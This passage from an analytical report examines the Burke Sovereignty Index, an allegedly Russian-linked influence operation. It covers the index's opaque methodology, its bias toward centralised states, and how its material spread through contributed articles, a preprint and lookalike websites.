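According to Šlerka, IBI claims to measure the "true sovereignty" of nearly 200 countries with the help of more than 100 experts from 50 countries. The index has seven dimensions, which are political, economic, technological, informational, cultural, cognitive and military.

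International Business Times' *The Burke Index* (2026), which appeared three weeks after OpenAI's report, defines the index's goal more precisely. The index is supposed to measure which decisions a state can make by itself, carry out, and stick to when other countries punish it for them. This is worth knowing, but nobody can observe it directly. A government may drop a plan because it fears sanctions, without outsiders ever hearing of it. Another may never face sanctions, so nobody learns whether it could withstand them. An index of this kind has to use stand-ins, such as foreign debt or arms imports, and the result depends on which ones its makers choose.

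The fullest account of IBI's data is in *When Small Countries Take Technical Sovereignty into Their Own Hands* (2026), a Foreign Policy Blogs article by Rachel Avraham, a journalist in Israel who has elsewhere written as an IBI expert. Avraham lists national statistics, data from organisations such as the UN and the World Bank, and "structured expert assessments from hundreds of specialists worldwide". These are respectable kinds of evidence, but Avraham does not name the data series IBI uses, and the World Bank alone publishes thousands. The article compares Albania with Montenegro but gives neither country a score. It refers readers to IBI for the "full methodology".

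Foreign Policy Blogs' *Greece vs. England* (2026) puts Britain's political sovereignty at "approximately 77/100". It also cites many other figures, such as the 61.31% of Greek voters who rejected their creditors' terms in 2015 and the 47% of British goods exports that go to the EU. A reader can look those up but can't calculate the 77 from them. The article gives no score for Greece.

The same article also states, "High performance in one dimension does not neutralize weakness in another." In an ordinary average, high scores do offset low ones, as Country A's 90s offset its 50s. An index-maker can limit this by multiplying the seven scores and taking the seventh root, which pulls the total towards the weaker scores. Country A would then get 64.3 instead of 67.1 with equal weights, and 71.1 instead of 74 with the double weights, while B would stay at 70. Either IBI uses a method like this,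 or the article's statement about IBI's index is wrong.

The preprint, *The Sovereignty Gap*, went up on the American Political Science Association's preprint site on 15 May 2026. Its abstract describes the scores much more carefully than the articles do, as "heuristic estimates" (rough ones) "rather than cardinally measured quantities". A measurement is cardinal when the gaps between values have a fixed size, as they do with kilograms. By this description, the gap between a 60 and a 70 does not represent a definite amount of sovereignty.

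That warning is honest, but it makes the total harder to justify. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, explains why in *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026). If an index-maker knows the order of the scores but not the distances between them, an average means little without "rather demanding assumptions". A composite score is normally an average, so IBI needs to explain its assumptions.

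The abstract also describes its "pilot scores" as "illustrative rather than externally replicated", yet IBI had supposedly finished the whole ranking months earlier. Before the index's release, Avraham promised a list of all UN member states that December in an opinion article, *Behind the Rhetoric of Sovereignty*. He wrote that the index would measure political, economic, technological and institutional independence. "Institutional" is not one of the seven dimensions, and he left out four that are. Avraham may have been simplifying for newspaper readers, or IBI may have settled on its dimensions late.

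The preprint's main finding is that military and economic dominance cannot keep a state autonomous while its education, supply chains, political cohesion and informational sovereignty decline. Testing this would require scores over several years and separate evidence of autonomy to compare them with. The abstract mentions case studies of Libya in 2011, Iran, the United States and China, which might supply some of that evidence. Without it, the finding follows from the index's design, because an index that combines seven components will always imply that strength in two of them isn't enough.

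To repeat the calculation, a reader would need the list of indicators, the source and year of each figure, the rule for putting the figures on one scale, the weights, and a rule for countries with missing data. For the experts' part, the reader would also need the questions, the number of people who answered for each country, and a measure of how much they disagreed. Neither the two Foreign Policy Blogs articles nor the preprint's abstract include any of this, although an abstract has no room for most of it. OpenAI called the index "purported proprietary", and "proprietary" usually implies that the owner keeps the method private.

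If IBI gives each country's seven scores alongside its total, an outsider could work out the weights, assuming the total is a weighted average. Seven countries with sufficiently different scores would provide seven equations for the seven unknown weights, and the remaining countries would show whether IBI used the same weights for every country. But this would reveal only the last stage of the calculation and would not explain how Britain got its 77.

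### Does state control of information raise a country's score?

Some of the dimensions suggest obvious indicators, such as trade for the economic one and arms production for the military one. "Informational" is less clear. A country might count as informationally sovereign because it has a strong press of its own and people can read what they like, or because the government decides what they can read. An indicator such as the share of news that comes from domestic outlets would give both kinds of country a high score, and a government could raise its score by blocking foreign websites.

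According to an article in the Ripon Forum, some governments use the term "cyber sovereignty" for what is in effect an attempt to wall off the domestic internet. The article adds that Russia has had the largest 15-year decline in Freedom on the Net, a regular assessment of internet freedom. The blocking that lowered Russia's score in that assessment could raise its score on an index that treats foreign websites as a form of dependence.

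The descriptions don't say what goes into the informational score, so it is unknown whether the Burke index works this way. Avraham's opinion article leans towards control. It lists dependence on "external information flows" among the weaknesses of modern states, and says that in a crisis weak states lose control over "narratives" as well as prices. A government that wants to control narratives needs some control over the media. But Avraham also wants states to build "social trust" and credible institutions, which censorship tends to damage.

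The overall ranking doesn't show whether the index rewards state control of the media. The United States ranks first and Switzerland third without such control, but each total combines seven dimensions, so both countries could have lost points for having a free press and made them up elsewhere.

"Cognitive" sovereignty is even vaguer. The preprint's abstract mentions "educational capacity", which may belong under this heading. If so, IBI could use school enrolment or test results, which exist for many countries. If the dimension is meant to measure how far people think independently of foreign influence, somebody has to judge what each country's citizens would believe without that influence, and no UN or World Bank dataset contains this information.

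The vague dimensions may also overlap. Suppose an index-maker deducts 20 points from a country's technological score for heavy use of foreign social networks. Under equal weights, the total falls by 2.9 points. If the index-maker also deducts 20 points each from the informational, cultural and cognitive scores for the same reason, the total falls by 11.4 points. The same fact then counts four times, although the index still appears to treat all seven dimensions equally.

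### Who did the scoring?

An index can reasonably use expert opinion. V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy, uses experts because many important features of politics don't appear in official records. For example, anyone can find out whether a parliament has the legal right to investigate the government, but it takes someone who knows the country to judge how far it does so in practice. V-Dem has developed statistical methods for combining such judgements and describes them publicly.

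The World Bank also relies on opinions. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025) explains how the Bank combines 35 sources, including household and firm surveys and expert assessments, into six measures of governance for more than 200 economies.

The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, assesses 137 developing and transition countries. Experts follow a standard codebook to give each country 49 scores, and they justify the scores in a country report that anyone can read online. Another expert on the country then reviews both, and the foundation compares results within and between regions to keep them consistent.

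IBI's phrase "structured expert assessment" could describe either a procedure like this one or a questionnaire that two people filled in quickly.

A hundred experts could have handled the workload. Scoring the UN's 193 members on seven dimensions takes 1,351 scores, or about 14 per expert if only one person set each score. Covering so many countries would have been harder. If the experts came from 50 countries, about 140 UN members had no expert of their own, and outsiders would have had to judge the cultural and cognitive sovereignty of places such as Tuvalu. By comparison, International IDEA generally leaves out countries with 250,000 inhabitants or fewer.

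It is also unclear whether the expert panel existed. Some of the people on IBI's list, including those from the Council on Foreign Relations, had never heard of the institute, though IBI may have used other people for the scoring. If IBI did survey experts, it would have invitations, a questionnaire and answers, which it could publish without names.

### Comparison with established indices

The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank separate from the American Council on Foreign Relations, publishes a European Sovereignty Index. It scores the 27 EU members on climate, defence, economy, health, migration and technology. In each area, the researchers choose two topics, such as trade and investment for the economy, and pick indicators for each. They score each country's capabilities and commitments separately. They then convert the results to a scale from 0 to 10, often adjusting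 for population, and take weighted averages.

ECFR lists its sources for each area, offers the scores as a spreadsheet and names more than 30 researchers who did the groundwork. The method summary gives no margins of error and doesn't state each weight, but a critic would know whom to ask and which figures to ask about.

International IDEA provides far more detail. It measures four broad attributes of democracy with 155 indicators and publishes a codebook and a guide to the technical procedures. Its staff built the indices with two outside experts, and five specialists in measuring democracy supervised the original design. Anyone can download the country scores and almost all of the underlying indicators for free.

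International IDEA doesn't give countries a single democracy score, which it calls a "mash-up", because a country can be strong in one respect and weak in another. It also reports how uncertain most of its scores are. On one measure it ranks the United States 46th, with a range of 40th to 54th. Barbados, one place lower, scores only 0.001 less on a scale from 0 to 1. The descriptions of the Burke index give no such ranges, so a reader can't tell whether fourth place is meaningfully different from tenth.

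In the table, the column on the Burke index follows the preprint's abstract, the Foreign Policy Blogs articles and Šlerka's account.

| | Burke Sovereignty Index | ECFR | International IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nearly 200 countries | 27 EU members | 174 countries, 1975–2025 |
| Subject | Seven dimensions of sovereignty | Six areas of European sovereignty | Four attributes of democracy |
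| Indicators | Not listed | Chosen for two topics in each area | 155, with a codebook |
| Data sources | National statistics, UN, World Bank, experts | Listed for each area | Listed, mostly downloadable |
| People responsible for the work | Unnamed experts | Named researchers | Staff, outside experts and an advisory board |
| Uncertainty | Not reported | Not mentioned in the method summary | Reported for almost all indices |

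People can disagree about what sovereignty is even when an index is well documented. In the article on Albania and Montenegro, Avraham treats EU data protection rules as a limit on Montenegro's autonomy, and Albania's freedom to write its own rules as a gain. ECFR measures how much each country contributes to Europe's joint ability to act, so working within common rules could count in a country's favour. Both positions are defensible. ECFR states its position at the start, including its belief that Europe should build this shared sovereignty, so readers who disagree can allow for it.

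IBI's concept of sovereignty also seems to shift within a single article. Avraham counts Albania's reliance on hydroelectric power as a weakness because droughts can cut the supply. That is a real danger, but the rivers are in Albania and the threat doesn't come from a foreign government. How well a country withstands shocks is a different measure from how freely it makes decisions, and a country could do well on one and badly on the other.

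### Is "pseudo-scientific" a fair description?

Meta called the index "pseudo-scientific" in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). Its short account of IBI doesn't explain the word or discuss the index's formula or data.

Measuring sovereignty is a legitimate aim, and researchers were attempting it long before IBI existed. *Closing the Sovereignty Gap* (Ghani, Lockhart and Carnahan, 2005) sets out the core functions a state must perform in the modern world and proposes an index to track how well it performs them. *A Composite Index of Formal Sovereignty for Small Islands and Coastal Territories* (Alberti and Goujon, 2020) measures degrees of sovereignty, because the usual division of islands into sovereign states and territories affiliated with another state hides large differences in how much they govern themselves.

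The preprint's abstract isn't really pseudoscience either. Pseudoscience usually overstates its certainty, whereas the abstract is more open about its limitations than many genuine papers, stating that the scores are rough and that nobody outside has replicated them.

The description much better fits the way IBI and its supporters used the scores, which they presented as measurements although readers had no means of checking them. The article that gave Britain "approximately 77/100" called this "a strong indicator of constitutional independence" and gave no margin of error. Avraham told readers that governments would soon face "measurable realities". Three months after the abstract called the pilot scores illustrative, IBI referred to "findings from the Sovereignty Index" in the statement that Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted.

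This doesn't prove that IBI invented the numbers. It may have a file with real World Bank data, a list of weights and the answers of a hundred people. Companies that sell political risk ratings often keep their formulas secret too, but their customers know who the company is and can compare its past ratings with what happened. IBI had no such track record, and for most of the index's public existence it didn't name anyone in charge. If IBI has the file, it could publish it, as ECFR did with its spreadsheet, and readers could then easily recalculate Britain's score of 77.

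## How did the index praise Russia and criticise the West?

OpenAI wrote that IBI promoted the index "to praise Russia and denigrate Western countries". However, according to Šlerka, the United States ranks first, followed by China, Switzerland and Russia.

Some journalists got the American result wrong. Ynetnews, for example, reported that the index gave lower scores to Western countries, including the United States, Germany and France. But OpenAI's own report quotes an IBI article in which Donald Trump has "the No. 1 sovereignty index in the world". Ynetnews may have assumed that an index used to denigrate countries must also give them low scores. It was right in one sense about Germany and France, since both rank below Russia.

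### Russia's fourth place

If Šlerka's top four are correct, Russia ranks above Ukraine, every EU member and every NATO member except the United States. Anyone who wanted to flatter Russia could therefore quote the ranking accurately and leave out the top three countries.

Neither OpenAI nor Šlerka gives a score for Russia, France, Germany or Ukraine, so their accounts don't show how far France is behind Russia. A rank can hide a very large gap. For example, the Lowy Institute (2025), an Australian think tank that measures power in Asia, ranks Russia fifth of 27 countries with a score of only 32.1 out of 100.

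Russia's high ranking alone is weak evidence of bias, because an honest researcher who defined sovereignty as the ability to defy other countries might well put Russia near the top. Russia has nuclear weapons, plenty of oil and gas, and a veto at the UN Security Council, and it has kept fighting in Ukraine under heavy sanctions. Lowy places it third in Asia for both military capability and resilience. The reasons behind the scores are more revealing.

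### What the scores reward

A few scores have appeared outside IBI's website. Rachel Avraham's *Measuring Sovereignty in an Age of Strategic Illusions* (Foreign Policy Blogs, 2026) includes those for the United States and China, and another Foreign Policy Blogs article (2026) includes those for Portugal and Argentina.

| | United States | China | Portugal | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 87.8 | 90.8 | Not given | Not given |
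| Economic | Not given | Not given | 71.6 | 49.8 |
| Technological | 95.4 | 91.6 | Not given | Not given |
| Informational | Not given | 93.2 | Not given | Not given |
| Cultural | Not given | 95.1 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Cognitive | 95.4 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Military | 96.0 | 94.5 | 45.4 | 52.4 |
| Total out of 700 | 650.9 | 649.1 | 472.4 | 428.7 |

The United States leads China by 1.8 points. Avraham writes that the total score is an average of statistics and expert assessments. If the two carry equal weight, expert scores about half a point lower on each dimension would have left the United States tied with China. First place therefore depends on very small differences of opinion among experts IBI has not identified.

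China's political score is 3 points higher than America's and almost 14 points higher than Britain's, which is about 77. Avraham attributes the American score to polarisation, government shutdowns and falling public trust, and the Chinese one to "centralized decision-making and high institutional cohesion". But China has no shutdowns because its parliament doesn't reject the government's budget, and a country where people can't organise an opposition will look cohesive. This method lowers the scores of countries where disagreement is visible.

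The informational score has a similar problem. Avraham writes that a "closed national digital ecosystem", without Western platforms, sustains China's score of 93.2. This suggests that a government can raise its score by shutting out foreign companies. Russia also has centralised rule and blocks Facebook and Instagram, so the same reasoning would help it. This advantage would come from what the index counts as strength, even if no figures were falsified.

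The index isn't neutral about democracy, because it treats open disagreement as weakness and censorship as strength. A contributor's article in International Business Times says the index doesn't assess how democratic a country is, though, and that may well be what its makers intended.

The index doesn't give every EU member a bad score or treat every shared power as a loss. Portugal, which belongs to both the EU and NATO, scores 43.7 points higher than Argentina. The article on Foreign Policy Blogs attributes much of the gap to EU membership. Portugal gave up its own currency and got stability and money in return, including €23 billion in EU cohesion funds for 2021–2027. Argentina kept control of its currency and has needed 23 IMF programmes since 1958.

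Argentina still gets the higher military score, although it spends only 0.47% of GDP on defence. The article's main explanation is that Argentina has no significant foreign military presence. By that standard, a country loses points for hosting allied troops, even if they make an attack less likely. The difference is 7 points out of 700, far too little to change the result of this comparison. IBI's country reports emphasised foreign bases much more.

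### The country reports

OpenAI found that some reports compared two countries, while those on a single country or bloc focused on critics of Russia's war, such as France, Germany and the EU. These reports described the weaknesses of Ukraine's supporters at length.

The choice of topics within a report matters as much. The index has 49 indicators, seven for each dimension, so a writer can find something discouraging about any country. In the article on the United States and China, Avraham gives America 95.4 for cognitive sovereignty but warns about its maths results and adult literacy. For China, Avraham lists museums and heritage sites, and presents low income as a merit by praising the country for almost matching America with "one-third to one-half" of its wealth per person. The article's own figures put the share at 28% to 40%.

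The reports that OpenAI quoted are much cruder than this.

IBI wrote that under President Emmanuel Macron "France was opened like a safe" and that its riches were now being sold "in parts". A researcher could test part of this claim by comparing how much of French industry foreigners owned before Macron took office in 2017 with how much they own now, and subtracting what French companies bought abroad. The quoted passage contains no such figure. IBI instead attributed the supposed sale to Macron's career at the Rothschild bank, which he left in 2012 before serving as a presidential aide and economy minister. It is odd for an institute in Tel Aviv to dwell on the Rothschild name, which has been common in antisemitic conspiracy theories since the nineteenth century.

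According to IBI, Trump arrived in Beijing with the United States at the top of the index and left after steps that amounted to "a voluntary reduction in autonomy". The published ranking does put the United States first, but the passage gives no new score to show a reduction. The lead was only 1.8 points, so a real reduction could have put China first. Governments also usually get something in return for concessions in a negotiation. If every voluntary concession reduced sovereignty, a state would lose some each time it signed a treaty, even one it had proposed.

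The report called for Germany to have "real military sovereignty, not dependence on American bases". American forces do have bases in Germany, and an index could reasonably count them. The report also wanted politicians who were loyal to the German people rather than to "corporate boards of directors in New York". This may be a dig at Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in 2025 and once chaired the supervisory board of the German arm of BlackRock, a New York investment company. No indicator can measure whom a politician secretly serves. The passage also makes demands about jobs and national identity, and is essentially an election speech, although International Business Times' contributor wrote that the index doesn't judge whether a country's political course is "right".

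One title, the only part OpenAI quoted, called Slovakia and Italy "Hostage-Countries" of the EU. "Hostage" implies that someone is holding them by force, though a comparison of their scores might be sensible. Italy helped to found what became the EU, and Slovakia joined in 2004 after a referendum. Either could leave, as Britain did in 2020. Decode39's *Russia's AI influence playbook reaches Italy* described a wider message that Western countries were becoming "increasingly dependent", which fits this title better than Ynetnews' account of low scores does.

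All four samples criticise the West, and none praises Russia. The public evidence for the praise is Russia's fourth place and OpenAI's description of the site. Brandt's article for the Council on Foreign Relations repeats that description almost word for word but adds no example of praise.

### Does joining NATO or the EU make a country less sovereign?

The reports on Germany and on Slovakia and Italy share an argument that doesn't depend on the index. According to this argument, a sovereign state makes its own decisions, so EU members have lost sovereignty because they make many decisions jointly, and most NATO members have lost it because they rely on the United States for part of their defence. A state outside both organisations has kept its sovereignty. Repeating this argument can favour Russia without naming it, because readers can work out that it applies to Russia, a large European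 country in neither organisation.

Avraham has made milder versions of the argument. Avraham warned in the opinion article on the rhetoric of sovereignty that countries were negotiating away their sovereignty in trade agreements, debts and digital platforms. The article on Foreign Policy Blogs treats EU rules as a limit on Montenegro's autonomy, but also says that they bring stability and better security. The attacks on France and Germany left out such benefits.

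People with no ties to Russia also worry about this. *Sovereignty* (2024), a study by France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, examines how far states can still exercise sovereignty when they all depend on one another. Greece is the usual example of the danger, since its voters rejected their creditors' terms in 2015 and got stricter ones within days. Greece had chosen to join the euro, but by then leaving would have cost so much that the choice was hard to reverse.

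The argument is weak because it assumes that a state loses any power it shares. EU decisions still affect small countries outside the EU. Switzerland, third in IBI's ranking, applies many EU rules to keep its access to the EU market and to the Schengen area of open borders, but it has no vote on them. Portugal can vote on EU rules, and although it can't set its own interest rates, the head of its central bank sits on the council that sets them for the whole euro area. Which country is more sovereign depends on whether one counts the decisions a state makes alone or the decisions it can influence.

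Alliances involve a similar exchange. *‘Autonomy plus’ meets ‘Sovereignty plus’* (Baldacchino, 2026) describes fully sovereign states that seek a larger country's protection because they can't protect themselves. Finland and Sweden did this when they joined NATO after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By the logic of IBI's report on Germany, they became more dependent on America, but their governments thought they were protecting their freedom to make any decisions of their own.

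NATO members also have more freedom than the word "hostage" suggests. In 1966 France left NATO's military command and made American forces leave the country, but it remained in the alliance. Türkiye is also a member, and Avraham's article on the United States and China presents it as a model because it makes about 70% of its military equipment at home, while Lithuania imports about 85%. On those figures, Lithuania is dependent largely because its arms industry is small, and leaving NATO would not change that.

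Legal scholars have not settled what sovereignty means inside the EU. Oršolić Dalessio (2014) concluded in *The Issue of Sovereignty in an Ever-Closer Union* that nobody could say definitively what preserving sovereignty involves, and that it was clear only that it could no longer be absolute.

The International Business Times contributor comes close to this view, writing that the index doesn't treat interdependence as a weakness in itself and that what matters is whether a country has alternatives if a partner cuts it off. By that test, an EU member that can buy from 26 partners on equal terms might be freer than a country with one large customer. IBI could have written a fair report on Germany by asking what the country could do if American forces left, instead of assuming that their presence was a loss.

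### The Russian idea of sovereignty

Russian foreign policy writers often use "sovereignty" to mean something that only a few powers have. *Russia’s Foreign and Security Priorities in the Era of World Turbulence*, from the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, counts Russia, China and India among four "truly sovereign major players", which leaves only one place for the entire West. An article from the Russian International Affairs Council, another think tank, says Russia has declared itself a "civilization-state", which the article calls the highest degree of sovereignty. It divides the world into those who claim global hegemony and states that want independence.

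IBI's reports fit this picture because they portray France and Germany as countries that have a flag and a parliament but take orders from elsewhere. The ranking fits it less well, since Switzerland ranks high without generally being seen as a major power, and India is missing from the top four. The resemblance also doesn't show who wrote the reports, because many French and German politicians make similar claims about Brussels and Washington.

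According to the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on international security, Russia makes an exception to state sovereignty for Ukraine, which it regards as part of a civilisation that Russia leads. It is unclear whether IBI's stated concern for German independence extends to Ukraine.

### Why let the United States win?

What follows is interpretation, because no public document explains why IBI's ranking came out as it did.

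The index ranks the United States first, China second, Switzerland third and Russia fourth. The top two match what people already believe about world power, and Switzerland is a small, rich and neutral country that few people dislike, so readers have little reason to suspect the list when they reach Russia. A ranking with Russia first would have looked like propaganda to most Western readers, and an editor would probably have rejected it.

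Ranking America first also gave IBI a more dramatic story about Trump, because giving away the top position in the world is more striking than dropping from thirtieth to thirty-first. American readers may also be more willing to listen to criticism from an institute that has just ranked their country first.

But IBI may simply have taken ordinary international data, left the results unchanged and saved its opinions for the reports. Any index that gives high scores for nuclear weapons, research spending and a large domestic technology industry will put the United States and China near the top, whoever compiles it. Both explanations could be true, since someone who wanted a believable ranking would have had little reason to change one that already looked right.

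### The missing report on Russia

Neither OpenAI nor Šlerka mentions an IBI report on Russia. If one exists, it would be the best test of whether IBI applied its standards evenly.

Such a report would have to discuss China. Since 2022, sanctions have cut Russia off from many Western suppliers and left it much more dependent on Chinese trade. According to the International Business Times contributor, dependence can become an instrument of pressure when a country relies on one partner and has no workable alternative. The Lowy Institute ranks Russia only 17th of 27 for economic relationships in Asia, because Russia has limited trade and investment with most countries there. A writer with the tone of the report on France could easily have written that Russia was selling itself to Beijing in parts.

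The comparison of Portugal with Argentina suggests that the index takes points from a country for having foreign troops on its soil. If so, Ukraine would lose points because Russia occupies part of it, while Russia would lose none for sending the troops.

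## How did its material get into other publications?

IBI was the only source for the scores on its website. Once another publication printed a score, later writers could cite that publication, and readers would assume that its editors had checked the number. Journalists call it circular reporting when one source ends up looking like several. According to Šlerka, the leaked Social Design Agency plan for an institute that others could cite included a marketing strategy for spreading its material.

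Repetition adds much less evidence than it seems to. Suppose an editor who checks figures prints 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. One such check multiplies the odds that a printed figure is true by four, and three independent checks multiply them by 64. If three outlets print the figure without checking it, the odds don't change, even though a reader still sees three publications.

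Operators planted IBI papers under invented names, and at least one self-described IBI expert contributed articles under a real name. Some content appeared on websites with names like those of famous magazines. Outsiders may also have cited IBI because they took it for a real institute. Only such citations would show that it had won any recognition.

### Papers by authors who did not exist

Meta reported that the operators were "seeding fabricated research papers featuring fictitious authors" on genuine academic hosting sites. It did not name the sites, papers or authors, or give the number of papers, so outsiders can't look the papers up or check whether anyone cited them. The Council on Foreign Relations article says that the operators "attempted" to seed such papers, whereas Meta's wording implies that the papers were posted.

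Meta's report also suggests what the papers were for. It gives the IBI network as its example of "full-stack synthetic personas", invented people whose photographs, videos and background material all come from AI. The background material could include biographies, graphics and research articles. Someone who doubted an analyst on Instagram might search for the name, find a paper on an academic site and stop doubting. Meta doesn't say that the fictitious authors were the same characters as the ones on Instagram, but the method would work best if they were.

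Some academic hosting sites let any registered user upload a file, while others have someone check that each submission is on topic, resembles research and doesn't copy existing work. Few confirm that the author is a real person. Even an ORCID, the identification number that many researchers put on their papers, is free to anyone who fills in a form.

A plagiarism check would also have missed these papers if they were newly written. It might have caught some of the copied articles on IBI's own website, but IBI didn't have to submit those to anyone. Emailing the university or institute named on a paper is the check most likely to expose an invented author, but sites that receive thousands of papers rarely have the staff to do it.

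### The index on a political science site

The Burke index reached one public academic site, the preprint site run by the American Political Science Association (APSA), the main professional body for political scientists in the United States. On 15 May 2026 the site posted the preprint *The Sovereignty Gap*, whose abstract describes the index and applies it to NATO burden-sharing and America's regional partnerships.

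Meta did not name the papers it found, so this one can't be counted among them. A real researcher could have used the Burke index without knowing who was behind IBI, so its use doesn't show that the author is fictitious. The abstract says the paper "introduces" the index, a word usually used by an index's makers. IBI had planned to present its full ranking the previous December, so the author may have been working with the institute or may have used the word loosely.

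The preprint carries a notice that it "has not been peer-reviewed at the time of posting". APSA's site put the same notice on *Democratic Tendency Index (DTI)* (September 2025), an unrelated paper about using public spending to detect democratic decline. The notice therefore seems to be standard, and doesn't mean that anyone at APSA doubted the Burke index.

It would be unfair to call this a failure of peer review, because nobody had reviewed the paper and APSA was open about what it had not checked. But citations that leave out APSA's notice can mislead readers. The preprint site runs on a Cambridge University Press platform, so a careless writer could turn "posted on APSA's preprint site" into "published by Cambridge". This would make the index sound as well tested as Samad's article on Pakistan, which Cambridge did publish.

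A preprint is also easier to cite than a think tank's web page, because it has a title, date, version number and abstract in the usual academic form. A student who would hesitate to cite IBI's website might be happy to cite APSA's, although the scores on both come from IBI.

Readers had one way to object publicly, which was to comment below a preprint on the site. Moderators don't approve comments before they appear, though they can remove those that break the rules. Anyone who had tried and failed to reproduce a score could have said so there.

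*The Sovereignty Gap* was still online in its first version on 11 July 2026. That was more than six weeks before OpenAI's report, so we can't tell from this whether or how APSA responded to the exposure.

### Two articles on Foreign Policy Blogs

Foreign Policy Blogs is a website for commentary on international affairs, and is not the magazine *Foreign Policy*. It published at least four articles in 2026 that used the index. Two of them, from January and March, promoted the institute while seeming only to cite it.

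The January article, on Foreign Policy Blogs, compares the digital policies of Albania and Montenegro. Albania offers about 95% of its government services online and has experimented with AI in public procurement. Montenegro follows EU rules on data protection and cybersecurity. The article finds advantages in both approaches and doesn't say which country is more sovereign. It presents all this as the view of "the Burke Institute" and ends by telling readers where to find IBI's methodology and rankings.

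IBI's website gave readers slightly more detail than the article did. According to Šlerka, its methodology page lists the indicators and data sources but doesn't give the experts' answers or explain in detail how the figures became scores. For some days after the October hack, the rankings weren't on the site. The Insider reported that it instead showed washing instructions for a pair of boxer shorts called "The Index".

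In March, Foreign Policy Blogs compared Greece, which gave up control of its currency when it joined the euro, with Britain, which left the EU and lost trade. The article cites a 26% fall in Greek GDP between 2008 and 2014 and a forecast that Brexit will cut Britain's national income by 4%. It concludes that both countries still partly depend on others. An economist could have written the same article without the index, which supplies only one number, Britain's political score. But the word "Burke" appears 13 times in the text and once in the title, in phrases such as "Burke terms" and "the Burke paradox". A reader unfamiliar with IBI might think these phrases came from an established school of thought.

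Neither article mentions Russia. On their own they are fairly ordinary commentary, and an editor looking for propaganda would have found nothing to cut.

Both carry Rachel Avraham's byline. The biography below them describes Avraham as head of the Dona Gracia Center for Diplomacy, editor of the Economic Peace Center and author of a book on the media and Palestinian women who carried out suicide bombings. It doesn't mention IBI. But before the index came out, Avraham had written an opinion article for JNS, a news service for Jewish media, "as an expert of the International Burke Institute". Avraham wrote in it that "our teams" had been working on the index for the past year.

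Readers of Foreign Policy Blogs therefore could not tell that the writer praising the method had claimed a part in producing it. This is the clearest screening failure in the case, and it is a common kind. Many sites that take outside contributions ask authors to declare such connections but rely on them to answer fully. An editor could have found this connection by searching for Avraham's name together with the institute's.

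It also weakens IBI's argument that use of its index didn't prove cooperation, because Avraham had described just such cooperation in print.

None of this shows that Avraham knew of any operators in Russia. The Insider similarly warns that Israeli politicians and other public figures who attended events did not necessarily know of a link to the Kremlin.

Foreign Policy Blogs seems to have edited the articles lightly, so it was unlikely to ask where the sovereignty scores came from. The March article refers to "England" in its title and near the end, although all its figures are for the United Kingdom. In May the site ran *Delegated Sovereignty vs Absolute Control* (2026), which compares Portugal and Argentina. It says that Portugal's public debt reached 132% of GDP in 2014 and had fallen to 89.7% by 2025, "a reduction of 44.4 percentage points", but the difference is 42.3 points. The larger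 figure would be right if the debt had peaked later at about 134%, but the article doesn't mention a later peak.

### One opinion article in two places

Readers of Avraham's article for JNS could at least see that an IBI expert was recommending IBI's index. Opinion editors generally accept that contributors have causes to promote. They look for factual errors and libel, and leave readers to judge the argument.

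But the article also made factual claims about research that nobody outside IBI could have seen. It said the data "already reveals" something unsettling about sovereignty, although the ranking was not yet public. Avraham wrote of a year's work by IBI's teams, but IBI's domain was less than ten months old. An editor could have asked to see the ranking or waited until it was published.

The *Jewish Exponent*, a Philadelphia newspaper, then ran the same text. JNS had described Avraham as head of the Dona Gracia Center, but the *Exponent* described Avraham as a news editor and political analyst at the English-language website of Israel's Channel 2 News. Channel 2 closed in 2017, so the newspaper had probably reused an old author note.

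Newspapers take syndicated articles partly to avoid the work of commissioning and editing, and they normally rely on the supplier's checks. The two publications would count as two items in a list of IBI's press coverage, but both were the same article by one person, who said in it that he or she worked with the institute.

### Websites named like famous magazines

IBI's content also appeared on websites with names similar to those of *Forbes* and *Rolling Stone*, according to Šlerka. The English version of the investigation adds that these sites imitated the magazines, but the Czech original says only that the names were alike. A site can have a similar name without copying a magazine's design or pretending to be it.

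Either way, the real magazines had no part in it. Their editors didn't see the material, so they couldn't have rejected it. The imitation fools people who notice the magazine's name in a link or search result and don't check the full address. Searching for the article on the real magazine's website would expose the imitation in under a minute.

It is unclear who owned the lookalike sites. If IBI's promoters built them, as the Doppelgänger campaign built copies of well-known news sites, they were part of the operation. If they belonged to somebody who publishes anything for a fee, IBI was only a customer. Meta found that a different Russian network had placed flattering articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, on "pay-to-play" news sites. One was called Wall Street Publication, a name that could remind readers of a better-known newspaper. The network then bought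 advertisements to attract readers.

Such a site does have a check of sorts, which is whether the payment goes through.

In the joint investigation with Delfi Estonia and Shomrim, VSquare reported that one of the experts who had spread IBI's material in Israeli media admitted to receiving cash for it, then later tried to retract the admission. This one person's statement is disputed, and it isn't evidence that anyone else who wrote about the index was paid. To an editor, though, a paid article of this kind would have looked like an ordinary contribution.

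### Did anyone cite IBI independently?

Šlerka writes that the index and several IBI studies made their way into reputable media and academic texts. How much recognition this shows depends on who wrote each text and why they mentioned IBI.

Several of the easily found media appearances were contributed pieces. Avraham's byline is on the JNS article, its reprint, and most of the articles on Foreign Policy Blogs. The International Business Times article was also contributed, and by the time it appeared, a search for the institute's name would have brought up the accusations. None of these pieces is evidence that a newsroom checked the index and decided to rely on it.

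Scholars who cite a Burke score pass on a number that nobody can check. Those who cite a paper from IBI's website may be passing on good research but crediting the wrong person, because so many of the papers were copied from real ones. Anyone who used IBI's copy of Samad's article would have credited the professor in Nottingham, and Samad would have lost a citation.

Peer review is poorly suited to catching either mistake. Reviewers judge whether a manuscript's argument holds up and seldom open every item in a long bibliography. They are more likely to question a source for the main argument than one for a remark in the introduction, where a sovereignty ranking would probably appear.

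Numbers are especially easy to pass on in this way because a writer can drop "77 out of 100" into a sentence without explaining it. Meta describes another Russian campaign that took advantage of how easily numbers spread. It invented a research institute to disguise opinion surveys aimed at Moldova. The campaign's surveys often asked emotive, leading questions, and its advertisements then presented the answers as trustworthy statistics.

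### Corrections

OpenAI, Meta and the Council on Foreign Relations mention no retraction by any outlet. All three wrote in August or early September, before most editors would have had time to act.

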